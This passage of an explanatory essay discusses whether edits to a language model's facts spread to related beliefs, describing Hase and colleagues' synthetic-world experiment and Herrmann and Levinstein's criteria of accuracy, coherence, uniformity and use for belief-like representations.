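To get definite answers, Hase and colleagues built an artificial world in which they set the connections between facts. They adapted 100,000 facts from Wikidata and made some depend on others, so that where people studied affected what job they were likely to have. They trained a model with 83 million weights on sentences about this world and fitted a Bayesian model to the same sentences. After an edit to someone's education, the Bayesian model calculates the probability of each occupation:

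P(job) = Σ P(job | university) × P(university), summed over the possible universities

Suppose the edit makes it 95 per cent likely that a woman attended a university where 60 per cent of graduates become politicians. The only other university she could have attended is one where 10 per cent do. The probability that she is a politician should then be 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 57.5 per cent.

The language model learned every edit. But when an edit should have changed the most likely answer to a related question, the model gave the new answer only 1 per cent of the time. The model was tiny, and was edited with a rank-one form of fine-tuning. It already broke basic rules of probability before any edit, for instance in the probabilities it gave to a claim and its negation.

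Hase and colleagues offer three explanations for why an edit might fail to spread. The editing method may be at fault, the model may be unable to keep its beliefs consistent, or it may be imitating the people who wrote its training text instead of maintaining beliefs of its own. In the last case, it isn't clear whose beliefs the edit was meant to change. Only the second and third explanations would count against beliefs in the weights, and a low score doesn't distinguish them from the first.

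Edits based on real changes avoid part of the problem because their consequences are matters of fact. After Sunak became Prime Minister, a model that still named Carrie Johnson as the Prime Minister's wife was wrong. Scores on invented edits are less reliable measures of belief, especially when the answer key depends on one of several reasonable ways to fill in the rest of the story.

### What an edit would have to show

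Herrmann and Levinstein propose criteria for deciding when an internal representation is belief-like, each of which can be met by degrees. They accept that many theories of belief, including dispositional ones, don't require such representations. They study internal representations because researchers can inspect and change a model's activations, whereas its behaviour gives only limited evidence. The criteria concern representations of truth in general, but can also be applied to an edit.

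Accuracy means that the representation should correctly mark claims as true or false where the model can be expected to know the answer. An edit that installs a falsehood can't meet this standard on its own, so researchers first need a probe that works on ordinary facts, and can then check whether it classifies the edited fact as true. The probe must also be accurate on more than one set of sentences. An earlier probe scored over 80 per cent on common facts, but only 40 to 60 per cent once the test included negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

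Coherence means that the representation should respect logic and not depend on wording. After the Sunak edit, the model should represent "Rishi Sunak is Prime Minister" as true and "Rishi Sunak is not Prime Minister" as false. It should also accept the first sentence when "and Paris is in France" is added to it. Liu and colleagues' edited models did poorly on a behavioural version of this test, often giving the new answer even when the prompt was negated. Perfect coherence is too much to require, since people don't have it either.

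Uniformity means that the same method of reading truth should work across subjects. A probe that classifies an unedited fact about plants as true should also classify an edited fact about politics as true. Herrmann and Levinstein describe this requirement as partly practical, because a representation that differed for every subject would be of little use to researchers. They also cite weak evidence that models don't fully meet it, since the direction that separates true from false sentences can differ between positive and negative statements. An edit could therefore fail this test because the probe is too simple.

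The last criterion, use, is that the model should rely on the representation when it decides what to write. This is the closest criterion to what propagation tests are meant to measure. In Herrmann and Levinstein's hypothetical example, a model advises someone to take an umbrella in the rain. Researchers then shift its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model recommends a newspaper instead, it was probably using that representation.

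A similar test for the Sunak edit would start with a model that correctly names Akshata Murty as the Prime Minister's wife. Researchers would shift only the representation of "Rishi Sunak is Prime Minister" towards false and ask again. If the model stopped naming Murty, it had probably been using the edited fact. If it still named her, it might have stored her name separately or found it in another way. An ordinary multi-hop question can't distinguish these cases. A truth probe can't either, because it doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe detects.

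These criteria apply to a model at one time, but editing involves change over time. Herrmann and Levinstein note that a model's beliefs might change through training, which alters the weights, or temporarily, as the model learns from its context. They hesitate to require beliefs to be stable when the weights change, but think it may be reasonable to expect some stability within a single run. By that standard, a weight edit could produce a new belief even if it replaced the old one abruptly. A prompted fact would look less like a belief if the model dropped it later in the same conversation for no good reason.
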